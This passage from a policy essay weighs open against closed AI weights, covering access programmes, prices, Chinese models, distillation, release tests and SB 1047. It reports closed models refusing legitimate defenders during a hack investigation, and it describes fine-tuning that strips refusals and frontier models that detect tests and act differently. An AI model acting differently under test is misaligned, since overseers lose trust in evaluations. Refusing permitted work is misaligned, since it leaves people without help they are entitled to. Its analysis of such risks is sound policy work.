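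Hugging Face's first statement did not name the models that had refused. Forlini (2026) cited the company's later technical account, which identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work" (*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the restrictions might block some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

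Hugging Face distributes open models and signed the July letter, so the story suits its interests, but OpenAI supports its account, saying that Hugging Face had already begun investigating with open models when the two companies made contact. This is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can lock out a defender in an emergency. Hugging Face advised others to set up a capable model on their own machines in advance, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

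A company with closed models could solve part of the problem by vetting defenders in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme only after the attack. Vetting also can't help a victim who must not send stolen passwords to another company. However, many victims have neither the hardware nor the engineers to run a model like GLM-5.2 themselves.

The attack complicates both sides' arguments. It came from closed models, which supports the signatories' warning that such models can fail out of public view. But OpenAI could respond by deactivating and encrypting the prototype and restricting researchers' access to it, none of which would have worked if thousands of people had already downloaded it.

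GLM-5.2 was also well behind the best closed models, but it was good enough to investigate one of the most sophisticated AI attacks so far. Reading a log of what an attacker did is easier than inventing the attack. If other defensive work is like this, open models somewhat behind the frontier could give defenders much of what they need while helping attackers less. That is a better argument for releasing them than the letter's demand for models as capable as the attackers', but it is based on one incident.

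### Who gets to use Mythos

Anthropic responded to the same problem by choosing which defenders would get access. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Under this effort, called *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), it promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair their software before models with similar capabilities became common.

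By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, this was a sensible place to start. A few organisations write the software that billions of people use, and when one of them corrects a flaw, all its users are protected. Giving those organisations early access provides much of the benefit to defenders without equipping attackers. This approach does less for a hospital that has to protect its own network or a company investigating a break-in. In June Anthropic extended access to 150 more organisations across 15 countries, in industries including power and healthcare, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

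Yann LeCun objected to the arrangement at the VivaTech fair that month, days after the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Maddyness reported that he acknowledged AI carries risks that people must reduce, but said that reserving access for a select few "is nothing more than a form of control". He thought it arrogant to believe that only a few people could be trusted with the technology.

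LeCun is right that Anthropic acquired real power over other organisations' security. Axios found that organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access. Anthropic also stood to profit, since it planned to charge participants for the model once their credits ran out. But "nothing more" goes too far. Anthropic controlled access to keep the model from attackers while its partners looked for flaws, and the partners found thousands.

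Outsiders had trouble judging how well this worked. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that developers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Anthropic has a fair reason to keep some details secret, since describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But the secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking whether the company picked the right defenders or whether its model was as exceptional as the company said.

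Anthropic has since tried to share the results of the model's work more widely than the model itself. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 21 August, it said that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. They cannot ask it to write an attack. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks.

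This is a promising compromise between open and closed, though a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, as Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox showed. A product built for one task may also be useless in an emergency its designers did not foresee. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, so the compromise does not resolve LeCun's objection.

### What open weights allow safety researchers to do

Defenders also include people trying to make AI models themselves safer, and some of their work is impossible through a company's ordinary service. A researcher with the weights can examine and change a model's internal calculations to see how its behaviour changes, or attack its safeguards by retraining it, as a criminal would. The UK's AISI says some of its safety research needs access to weights.

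In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on filtering, for example, Kyle O'Brien and his colleagues needed the weights to try to undo their own protection. The researchers who later found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss could run their test without asking OpenAI for access. If they had needed the company's permission, readers would have had more reason to doubt a favourable result.

Open weights also make it easier to correct mistaken claims. When Fort published his results in April 2026, a reader named Chase Brower gave the repaired FreeBSD code to one of the small models Fort had used, and it still reported a flaw. Fort reran the test on six models and found that only one recognised the repaired code as safe every time, so most of them would give programmers too many false alarms. He added this to his article on 9 April, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Brower would have needed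 access from Anthropic to run the same check on Mythos Preview.

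## Competition, prices and commercial interest

If the licence allows, a company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, entering the market without paying to train its own. In 2025, 16 companies sold access to the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

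Companies that sell the same open model compete on price, speed and service, which pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. In the summer of 2025, users paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Nagle and Yue attribute the gap mainly to competition, though outsiders do not know what the closed models cost to run.

Free weights also give companies a base for their own products. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. Anysphere has since estimated that having AI write a web browser from scratch would cost a little over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but $1,339 with the work divided between Composer and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com. Anysphere profits from such comparisons, but its cheaper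 option still used a closed model, Opus, for part of the work.

Customers who can change suppliers also have more bargaining power. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites a Menlo Ventures estimate that three providers handled about 88% of American businesses' use of models through their own software. The article's author works for Reflection, which signed the July letter in favour of open weights. Customers can have reasons besides price to switch. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied an online forum for people who run models themselves. Members valued privacy and a model that no company could change without warning, but complained that open models were hard to set up and in some ways worse than closed ones.

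### One company's monthly bill

Suppose a company uses AI to answer 100,000 customer enquiries a month. For each one, the model reads 10,000 tokens, including the customer's history and the company's rules, and writes 2,000. That makes 1 billion tokens of input and 200 million of output.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, from Doubleword, a company that hosts open models, lists $1.32 and $3.96 for immediate answers and half those prices for work that can wait.

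| Model | Input | Output | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 for everything | $8,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| V4 Pro for everything | $1,320 | $792 | $2,112 |
| V4 Pro for everything, with delayed answers | $660 | $396 | $1,056 |
| Fable 5.2 for the hardest tenth, V4 Pro for the rest | $1,988 | $1,513 | $3,501 |

Using V4 Pro for everything saves $13,888 a month, or 87%. But a weaker model makes more mistakes, which also cost money. If correcting each one takes $5 of an employee's time, the saving disappears once V4 Pro gets about three more enquiries per hundred wrong than Fable 5.2.

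The table assumes that both models use the same number of tokens. It also leaves out Anthropic's discounted price of $0.20 per million tokens for text its system has recently processed. If 80% of the input qualified, the Fable bill would fall to about $9,760, not counting any charge for storing the text.

Open models also differ widely in price. In July 2026 Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, while DeepSeek charged about 87 cents for an earlier version of V4 Pro. Doubleword charges more than four times as much as that for the August version. DeepSeek may run its models more efficiently than Doubleword, or it may have sold access at a loss to win customers.

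### What users lose by staying with closed models

Nagle and Yue tried to estimate how much users could save by switching from closed models to open ones. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one account. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and took about 96% of the revenue. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed models on a test of graduate-level science.

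For each week that summer, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that were both worse and more expensive than an available open one. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for instance, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, but developers used GPT-4.1 far more. The researchers then recalculated the bill as if every user of such a closed model had switched. Total spending on OpenRouter fell by 57% to 80%, depending on the test and on which open model they chose as the replacement. They applied the median to an estimate of the whole market in 2025:

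$$\$35.1\ \text{billion} \times 0.706 \approx \$24.8\ \text{billion a year}$$

This extrapolation is bold, because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market. Its users probably find switching easier than most customers do, so Nagle and Yue think their estimate is conservative. Other estimates of the market's size would raise the estimated savings to as much as $48.3 billion.

More importantly, "better" here means a higher score on a published test, which a company may have good reasons to ignore. It may have spent months adapting its software to one model, or want a supplier it can sue. As the customer-service example showed, a small difference in reliability can outweigh a large difference in price. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and describe their figure as the value that users implicitly place on everything the tests and prices leave out. They also suspect that some users don't know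 about the alternatives, or wrongly believe that an open model would expose their data to competitors. Users could also get some of the savings by switching to newer closed models, which were better and cheaper than some that people were still using.

Most of the $24.8 billion would also be a transfer from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to their customers, not a gain to the economy as a whole. Nagle and Yue estimated that open models were already saving their users much less, between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year.

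Developers have since moved toward open models, which accounted for 69.1% of the tokens in a more recent OpenRouter snapshot, according to the investor Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. This suggests that a delay in switching partly explains the puzzle in 2025. But token share is a poor measure of revenue, because tokens from open models cost much less. Large businesses may also be slower to switch than OpenRouter's developers.

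### Whether cheap copies discourage investment

A developer may not recover the cost of training a model if competitors can quickly match it and give theirs away. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on a model and earns $400 million a month from it, after running costs, until an open model catches up and takes its customers. The company needs a five-month lead to break even. By Nagle and Yue's measure, open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed ones on the science test in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later. The company would earn about $2.5 billion in 27 weeks but only $1.2 billion in 13, so it would not train the model if it expected the shorter lead.

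Some customers stay with closed models even when an open model catches up, so some of the spending that Nagle and Yue count as avoidable pays for the next generation of closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 and that businesses keep paying its premium prices. In June, the newsletter Interconnects predicted that the leading closed companies would become an oligopoly, much like today's cloud providers, while open models would create more value overall but spread it among many firms.

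Developers' reasons for paying to train open models are harder to explain. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face to estimate developers' incentives, and finds that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must expect to gain later. If those expectations change, developers may stop releasing weights. The supply of open models may also depend on closed ones. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi) points out that if the accusations of distillation are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". In that case, less investment in closed models would eventually slow the development of open ones too.

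### What bond markets suggest

Investors' expectations about AI may affect the yield on government bonds, the annual return a buyer gets. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in future, or if they expect a catastrophe, so borrowers have to offer higher yields. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that American yields fell around the release of major AI models, nearly all of them closed.

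Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added more open models to the test. His sample contained 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed. He estimated how yields moved from 15 business days before a release to 15 days after it:

$$\Delta y_t = \sum_{i \in \text{open}} \sum_{s=-15}^{15} \alpha_s \, \mathbb{1}[t = t_i + s] + \sum_{j \in \text{closed}} \sum_{s=-15}^{15} \beta_s \, \mathbb{1}[t = t_j + s] + \mu + \varepsilon_t$$

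Here $\Delta y_t$ is the change in the yield on day $t$, and $\mu$ is the ordinary daily trend. The bracketed terms equal 1 $s$ days from a release and 0 otherwise. So $\alpha_s$ is the average extra change $s$ days from an open release, $\beta_s$ is the same for a closed one, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the unexplained remainder. Adding up the daily values of $\alpha_s$ or $\beta_s$ gives the total extra change around that kind of release.

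Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. When Björkegren combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero. The models' performance did not explain the difference, and neither did whether the open models came from China.

In his further checks, the fall around closed releases and the gap between the two groups held up better than the rise around open releases. The sample is small, and the method assumes that companies don't time their releases around other events that move bond markets. Part of the gap seems to reflect expected inflation, because the gap is about two-fifths smaller for inflation-protected bonds.

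Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that open models are good for the economy. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead more kinds of firms to borrow and invest, but investors may instead expect faster growth or a greater risk of disaster. He discloses that he advises the Microsoft AI Economy Institute.

### American companies on Chinese models

In its November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee, together with the House's committee on China, examined three American companies that had chosen Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the cases:

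- Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American providers' machines. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day.
- DoorDash has made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families. It told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.
- Anysphere's use of a Moonshot model in Composer 2 became public only after an independent developer noticed it.

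The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year. In the most recent ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The committees' chairmen acknowledged in a July letter to DoorDash that Chinese models can offer good performance, lower costs and more room for adaptation.

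They nevertheless compare these models to telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear that AI will be harder to remove, since companies can rename a model and build it into other products. Anysphere's case supports that point, but DoorDash's evidence suggests that most models are easier to replace than radio masts.

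The chairmen also warn that cheap models may become expensive once users depend on them. They point to new licences that require large commercial users to negotiate terms, and to reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its best models. But a developer cannot easily raise the price of weights it has already released under a permissive licence, because other companies can keep selling access to them. It can charge more only for its next model. The danger is greater if cheap Chinese models first drive American open-weight developers out of business.

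Chinese companies and their government have several reasons to accept low prices. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for Congress, argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers use AI, which produces data from the physical world. The House committees believe that Beijing also wants foreigners to depend on Chinese technology, and say that state funds and subsidised computing help the leading developers withstand heavy losses. Artzi cautions that outsiders probably cannot tell how far these companies depend on the state.

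According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report makes 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Such a ban would protect some American developers from competition, but most private companies would still be free to choose which models they use.

### The argument over distillation

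People who disagree about distillation often mean different things by it. The signatories of the July letter defend it as a normal technique. Dario Amodei objects to Chinese companies using it on a large scale to get around limits on chip sales, since a company with too few chips can learn from a model someone else has already trained. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said his agency regards Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported.

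American officials are confident that large-scale copying has happened. According to Bot Mutiny, the National Security Agency and two other federal agencies assessed in September 2026 that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The House committees add that the developers used fraudulent accounts and disguised their connections.

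It is less clear how much the copying contributed. DeepSeek reported that training R1 cost only $294,000, which the Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) attributes partly to distillation. That figure excludes the cost of the base model R1 started from. Distillation has also become harder. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* explained in March 2026 that a developer could once train a student model on a teacher's complete answers. For today's coding agents, the training environments and tasks matter more, and closed companies can easily hide these. A Chinese company still needs chips to train the student model and run it for customers, so distillation weakens chip controls without making them pointless.

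Whether distillation counts as theft depends partly on how theft is defined. The original developer still has its model but loses some of its advantage over competitors. Creating false accounts is deceptive either way, and companies can act against that without objecting to distillation itself. Axios reported that advocates of open models warned that treating distillation as theft could in practice restrict independently built open models. The worry is reasonable because much of the evidence about who copied what is in the closed companies' own customer records.

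Critics also say Anthropic is poorly placed to accuse Chinese companies of wronging it, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's accusation is false.

### Who gains from which rules

David Sacks, the White House adviser, has said that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they were meant to restrain. Yann LeCun made a similar accusation against Anthropic, saying that companies wanted to regulate open models out of existence.

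Such rules need not mention open models. If every developer must pay for a $5 million safety test, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, but a small one may give up. A rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would go further and in effect ban open release, because nobody can withdraw weights after publishing them.

OpenAI and Anthropic stand to gain from limits on open competitors, but Anthropic has not supported every rule that would help it. Amodei opposed barring American businesses from using Chinese models, although Anthropic could have won some of those customers, and the tests he wants would also cover Anthropic's models. Export controls also cost Anthropic money by taking its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026. Commercial interest therefore explains only part of Anthropic's position, though the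 tests Amodei wants could still burden smaller competitors more.

Other businesses gain when models are free. Cheaper models increase demand for whatever is needed to run them, much as cheaper cars increase demand for petrol. Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family of open models because it expects them to increase demand for its chips and software, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Microsoft rents out the computers on which customers run open models and also sells access to OpenAI's closed ones, so it can profit either way. Both companies would also profit if the July letter's request for wider access to computing power led to public spending.

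### Meta and OpenAI change position

Meta used to be the best-known American supporter of open models. In September 2023 LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, told a Senate committee that openness would make AI safer and spread its benefits. He said that a shared base model could become an industry standard, but that not every model should be open (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). In an open letter of July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that giving models away would not reduce Meta's revenue because the company did not make its money by selling access to them. He added that an open standard would protect Meta from depending on a competitor's technology.

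A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, and the company has since launched closed models. Safety and commercial interest could each explain this, since more capable models are more dangerous to release, more expensive to train and more valuable to keep private.

If Meta had concluded that releasing such models was too dangerous, it would probably also have worried about other companies releasing similar ones. Instead it signed the July 2026 letter against premature restrictions. This makes a commercial explanation somewhat more likely, though Meta could consistently believe that each developer should decide for itself. Its earlier arguments for openness did not become weaker when it stopped acting on them. But a country or company that had relied on Meta to keep releasing its best models would have made a mistake, because Zuckerberg's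 2024 letter had promised openness on the grounds that it suited Meta's business.

OpenAI seemed to change its position much faster. In July 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, and days later OpenAI signed the letter.

The two positions are closer than they look. OpenAI had already released an open-weight model, and its spokesperson had told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". The company wanted a national framework for evaluating new models and managing their risks. The letter does not rule that out, and it does not oblige anyone to release anything. But no important new evidence about the dangers of open weights appeared in those few days, while the list of signatories was growing and people had begun to notice who was missing. OpenAI's signature is therefore weak evidence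 that it had become less worried.

### What a motive shows

A company's motive affects how much its word is worth. Suppose $T$ means that a claim is true and $S$ that the company makes the claim. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is true change like this:

$$\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(\text{not } T \mid S)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S \mid \text{not } T)}$$

The last fraction measures how much one learns from hearing the company make the claim. Suppose a chip maker would have a 95% chance of saying that open models are safe if they were, and a 90% chance if they weren't. Its statement would raise the odds that they are safe by a factor of only about 1.06, so it is almost useless as evidence. But it isn't evidence that open models are dangerous either, and people who treat a commercial interest as a refutation wrongly assume that it is.

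Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models is an example, although he may also have wanted to look reasonable to critics who accused Anthropic of seeking a ban.

None of this applies to an argument that people can check for themselves. Other testers could confirm what Anthropic found about GLM-5.3, whatever the company's reasons for publishing it. Nvidia's interest in selling chips doesn't alter the prices hosting companies charge for V4 Pro. A motive still matters when every published fact is correct, because it can influence which facts a company publishes.

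The same reasoning applies to the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic's commercial interest in a safety rule is a good reason to read the rule closely, but the rule's merit depends on what it requires, how much harm it would prevent and which developers could afford to comply.

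## Releasing models only after safety tests

A government can let developers publish an open-weight model once tests show that the risk is acceptable, which is a middle course between banning such models and letting developers publish whatever they like. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued in June 2026 that governments should treat frontier models like aircraft, which must pass an inspection before anyone may sell them. Anthropic (2026) published the details that month in its *Advanced AI Framework*.

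Two other proposals deal specifically with open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a detailed procedure. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and so has an interest in rules that permit open release. The other five work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation.

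| | Anthropic | Özcan and colleagues | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer and an independent evaluator | The developer, using methods from government safety institutes | The developer, with outside auditors for the most capable models |
| For what | Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, automated AI research | Mainly cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, loss of control |
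| Threshold | More than $10^{25}$ calculations in training, by a developer with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | For the safety institutes to set | A combined judgement, stricter for open models than for closed ones |
| After a failure | Possible fines, or a ban on further releases until the developer fixes the problem | Access for vetted researchers only, or no release | Restricted or staged release, or suspension if the model crosses a "red line" |

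Anthropic's framework has no separate rule for open weights. An evaluator would judge the model "as deployed", taking its safeguards into account, but the framework does not specify whether that means the file the developer publishes or a version that criminals later modify. In extreme cases the government could also order a developer to restrict a model already in use, but this would not affect downloaded copies. Amodei's later proposal, as reported on 30 November by Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, would also let the government block a company from training a frontier model or using it internally.

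Özcan and colleagues base their middle tier on a practice in medicine. UK Biobank gives health data only to researchers it has approved, and a developer could share model weights the same way, or let researchers experiment on its own machines without receiving the weights. Giving researchers the weights risks a leak. Meta gave the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Keeping the research on the developer's machines avoids this risk, but it also lets the developer see the research and stop it.

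### An imagined model

Suppose a company with $200 million in revenue and a research budget of $600 million trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token:

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 1.8 \times 10^{25}$$

This exceeds Anthropic's computing threshold, but the developer is too small to meet either financial threshold, so the framework would not cover it. That fits poorly with Amodei's request in July for tests of *all* sufficiently capable models, though the framework suggests adding a capability threshold later.

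Under the procedure from Concordia AI and Z.ai, a company decides before training what dangerous material to leave out of the data. It also estimates how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, a difference that tends to grow as models get larger. After training, the company tests the model. Suppose it completes 3 of 100 hacking tasks, partly because it refuses most of them. A team then fine-tunes the model to remove the refusals, and it completes 14. The company has to base its release decision on the 14, because a skilled attacker will be able to get the same result.

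The company then compares the result with what is already available. If the best downloadable model completes 9 tasks and the best closed one 16, the release would give attackers something new, though nothing beyond what the best closed model can do. It also asks who could use the model. Most people could not remove the safeguards, but one professional team could do it and publish the modified model for everyone else. Finally, it considers how well society could cope, for example how fast software makers can fix the flaws the model finds.

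Suppose the company places the model in the "yellow zone", where the risk is tolerable only with precautions. It could give security firms early access and sell the model through its own service while it decides whether to release the weights. If the altered model had instead crossed a red line by helping novices make a biological weapon, the company would suspend the release. It could retrain the model on filtered data, but would then have to repeat the affected tests. If the danger became known only after publication, the company would have to rely on hosting sites and other defenders.

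The procedure describes thoroughly what to test but is vague about what result is bad enough. It sets no numerical threshold for whether 14 tasks means yellow or red, and the company, which wants to release its model, decides for itself. Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as a practical example, but they do not say what test result would have kept the weights private.

### The unilateralist's curse

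If nine developers withhold a dangerous model and a tenth releases an equivalent one, the public is about as exposed as if all ten had released theirs. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek openly released an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but Anthropic's precautions could not have protected anyone from R1. Amodei wrote in November, in the essay that Stanton reported on, that "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger everyone, even if most others operate safely.

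Defection can result from an honest mistake as well as from bad faith. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 as the *unilateralist's curse*. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own estimate of whether it is a good idea, the most optimistic of them decides for the whole group. A larger group is more likely to include someone whose estimate is badly wrong.

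Suppose ten developers each have a model that is in fact too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten get it right is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so

$$P(\text{at least one releases}) = 1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

To bring this down to 10%, each developer would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 1%.

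Real developers' mistakes are not independent. They read the same papers, run many of the same tests and hire each other's staff. If half the time they all share one judgement, right or wrong, and otherwise judge independently, the figure falls to

$$0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 65\% \approx 38\%$$

If they always share one judgement, it is 10%. But they will then all miss any danger that the common test misses.

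The example also assumes that all ten developers are equally careful. If nine of them have a 1% chance of error and one has a 50% chance, the risk of a release is about 54%, although the average chance of error is under 6%. The risk therefore depends more on the least careful developer than on the average. A company that keeps its weights private for commercial reasons adds nothing to the risk, however poor its judgement.

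Developers can also learn from each other's decisions. If nine competent rivals have withheld similar models, the tenth should consider whether they know of a danger it has missed. But their decisions are weaker evidence of danger if they earn money by keeping their models closed.

A compulsory test reduces the unilateralist's curse because a developer's optimism is no longer enough to release a model. But it also makes it more likely that a safe model will be blocked. Suppose each of ten independent developers has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking a safe model dangerous. The chance that all ten withhold it is about one in ten million, while a single regulator with the same error rate would block it one time in five. That risk is worth taking for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but hard to justify for one whose worst likely use is spam.

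### What the tests can miss

Safety tests can examine a model only as it is at the time, and other people will keep changing an open model after its release. Tse and colleagues concede that a few harmful examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can prompt the model to write those examples instead of collecting them. Ordinary customers can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data. Methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge often only hide it, and in one experiment, fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored it.

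The best approach so far is for testers to attack the model before criminals can. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and found that even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that the company had not rated as highly dangerous. Such a test gives much better evidence than counting refusals, but it underestimates the risk if somebody later finds a better training method or connects the model to better tools. Some frontier models can also detect tests and may behave differently during them.

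These gaps justify a margin of safety, which should be larger for open models because the developer cannot correct a mistake. A test that catches most dangerous models is still useful, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

### Who would run them, and who would pay

Few organisations can do this work yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a governance proposal that OpenAI published shortly before Anthropic's, and concluded that most of the necessary measurement methods, thresholds and assessors did not exist. Anthropic also admits that there is no mature set of independent evaluators, but it would require developers to engage an evaluator within six months of a law taking effect. It warns that companies may look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases.

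Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Critics made that accusation again after a July post in which CEO Dario Amodei denied wanting to ban open models. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) replied that Anthropic just wanted to ban everything that makes open models good, and pointed out that the company had never released one.

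Anthropic's financial thresholds partly address this criticism because they exempt startups and universities. But they also exempt the imagined company, whose model could be as dangerous as a larger competitor's. Tse and colleagues suggest basing the tests on the model's capabilities instead, with the most demanding tests for models that surpass the best closed models and simple tests for those far behind. This targets the danger better, but a small company with a very good model would face a large bill. Public funding for evaluators, which Anthropic also proposes, would help with that and make evaluators less dependent on the companies they judge.

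### California's SB 1047

Researchers had already fought over a compulsory safety rule in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million and took more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test for "critical harms" such as mass-casualty weapons, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the bill also placed duties on the auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

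Open models were a large part of the dispute. If somebody spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that the result would not cause critical harm. A company with a closed model can meet that duty by watching its customers, but one that publishes weights has to meet it before release, for every version that anyone might make.

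Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill and called it a bare minimum. Yann LeCun opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team. All three had commercial ties to AI. LeCun worked for Meta, which was releasing its Llama models. Li had just co-founded an AI startup, and Ng invested in others.

Ng argued that the law should regulate uses of a technology rather than the technology itself, since the same electric motor can drive a blender or a guided bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) later used SB 1047 to examine the strengths and weaknesses of regulating models instead of their uses. Ng's approach works well for a bank or a hospital, which a regulator can inspect, but badly for an anonymous criminal with a downloaded model, because the developer may be the last person the law can reach before harm happens.

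Li feared that programmers would stop building on open models if developers had to be able to shut those models down. The final bill required a shutdown ability only for copies the developer controlled, which met much of her objection. It still held developers responsible for other people's fine-tuning, and no developer could be sure of meeting that duty with the safeguards available.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that this could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Any threshold based on computing power, including Anthropic's, has this weakness.

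A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported. It lets developers release models without anyone's approval. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, they must publish their safety procedures, report on risks before releasing powerful models, and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases.

Anthropic's position has changed considerably. In July 2024 it asked California to drop the parts of SB 1047 that allowed enforcement before any harm had occurred, and after the bill was amended it said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block a model before release. He says that a strict law might have missed the risks in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form they would take, and that the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview have since resolved that uncertainty.

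### Countries that stay out

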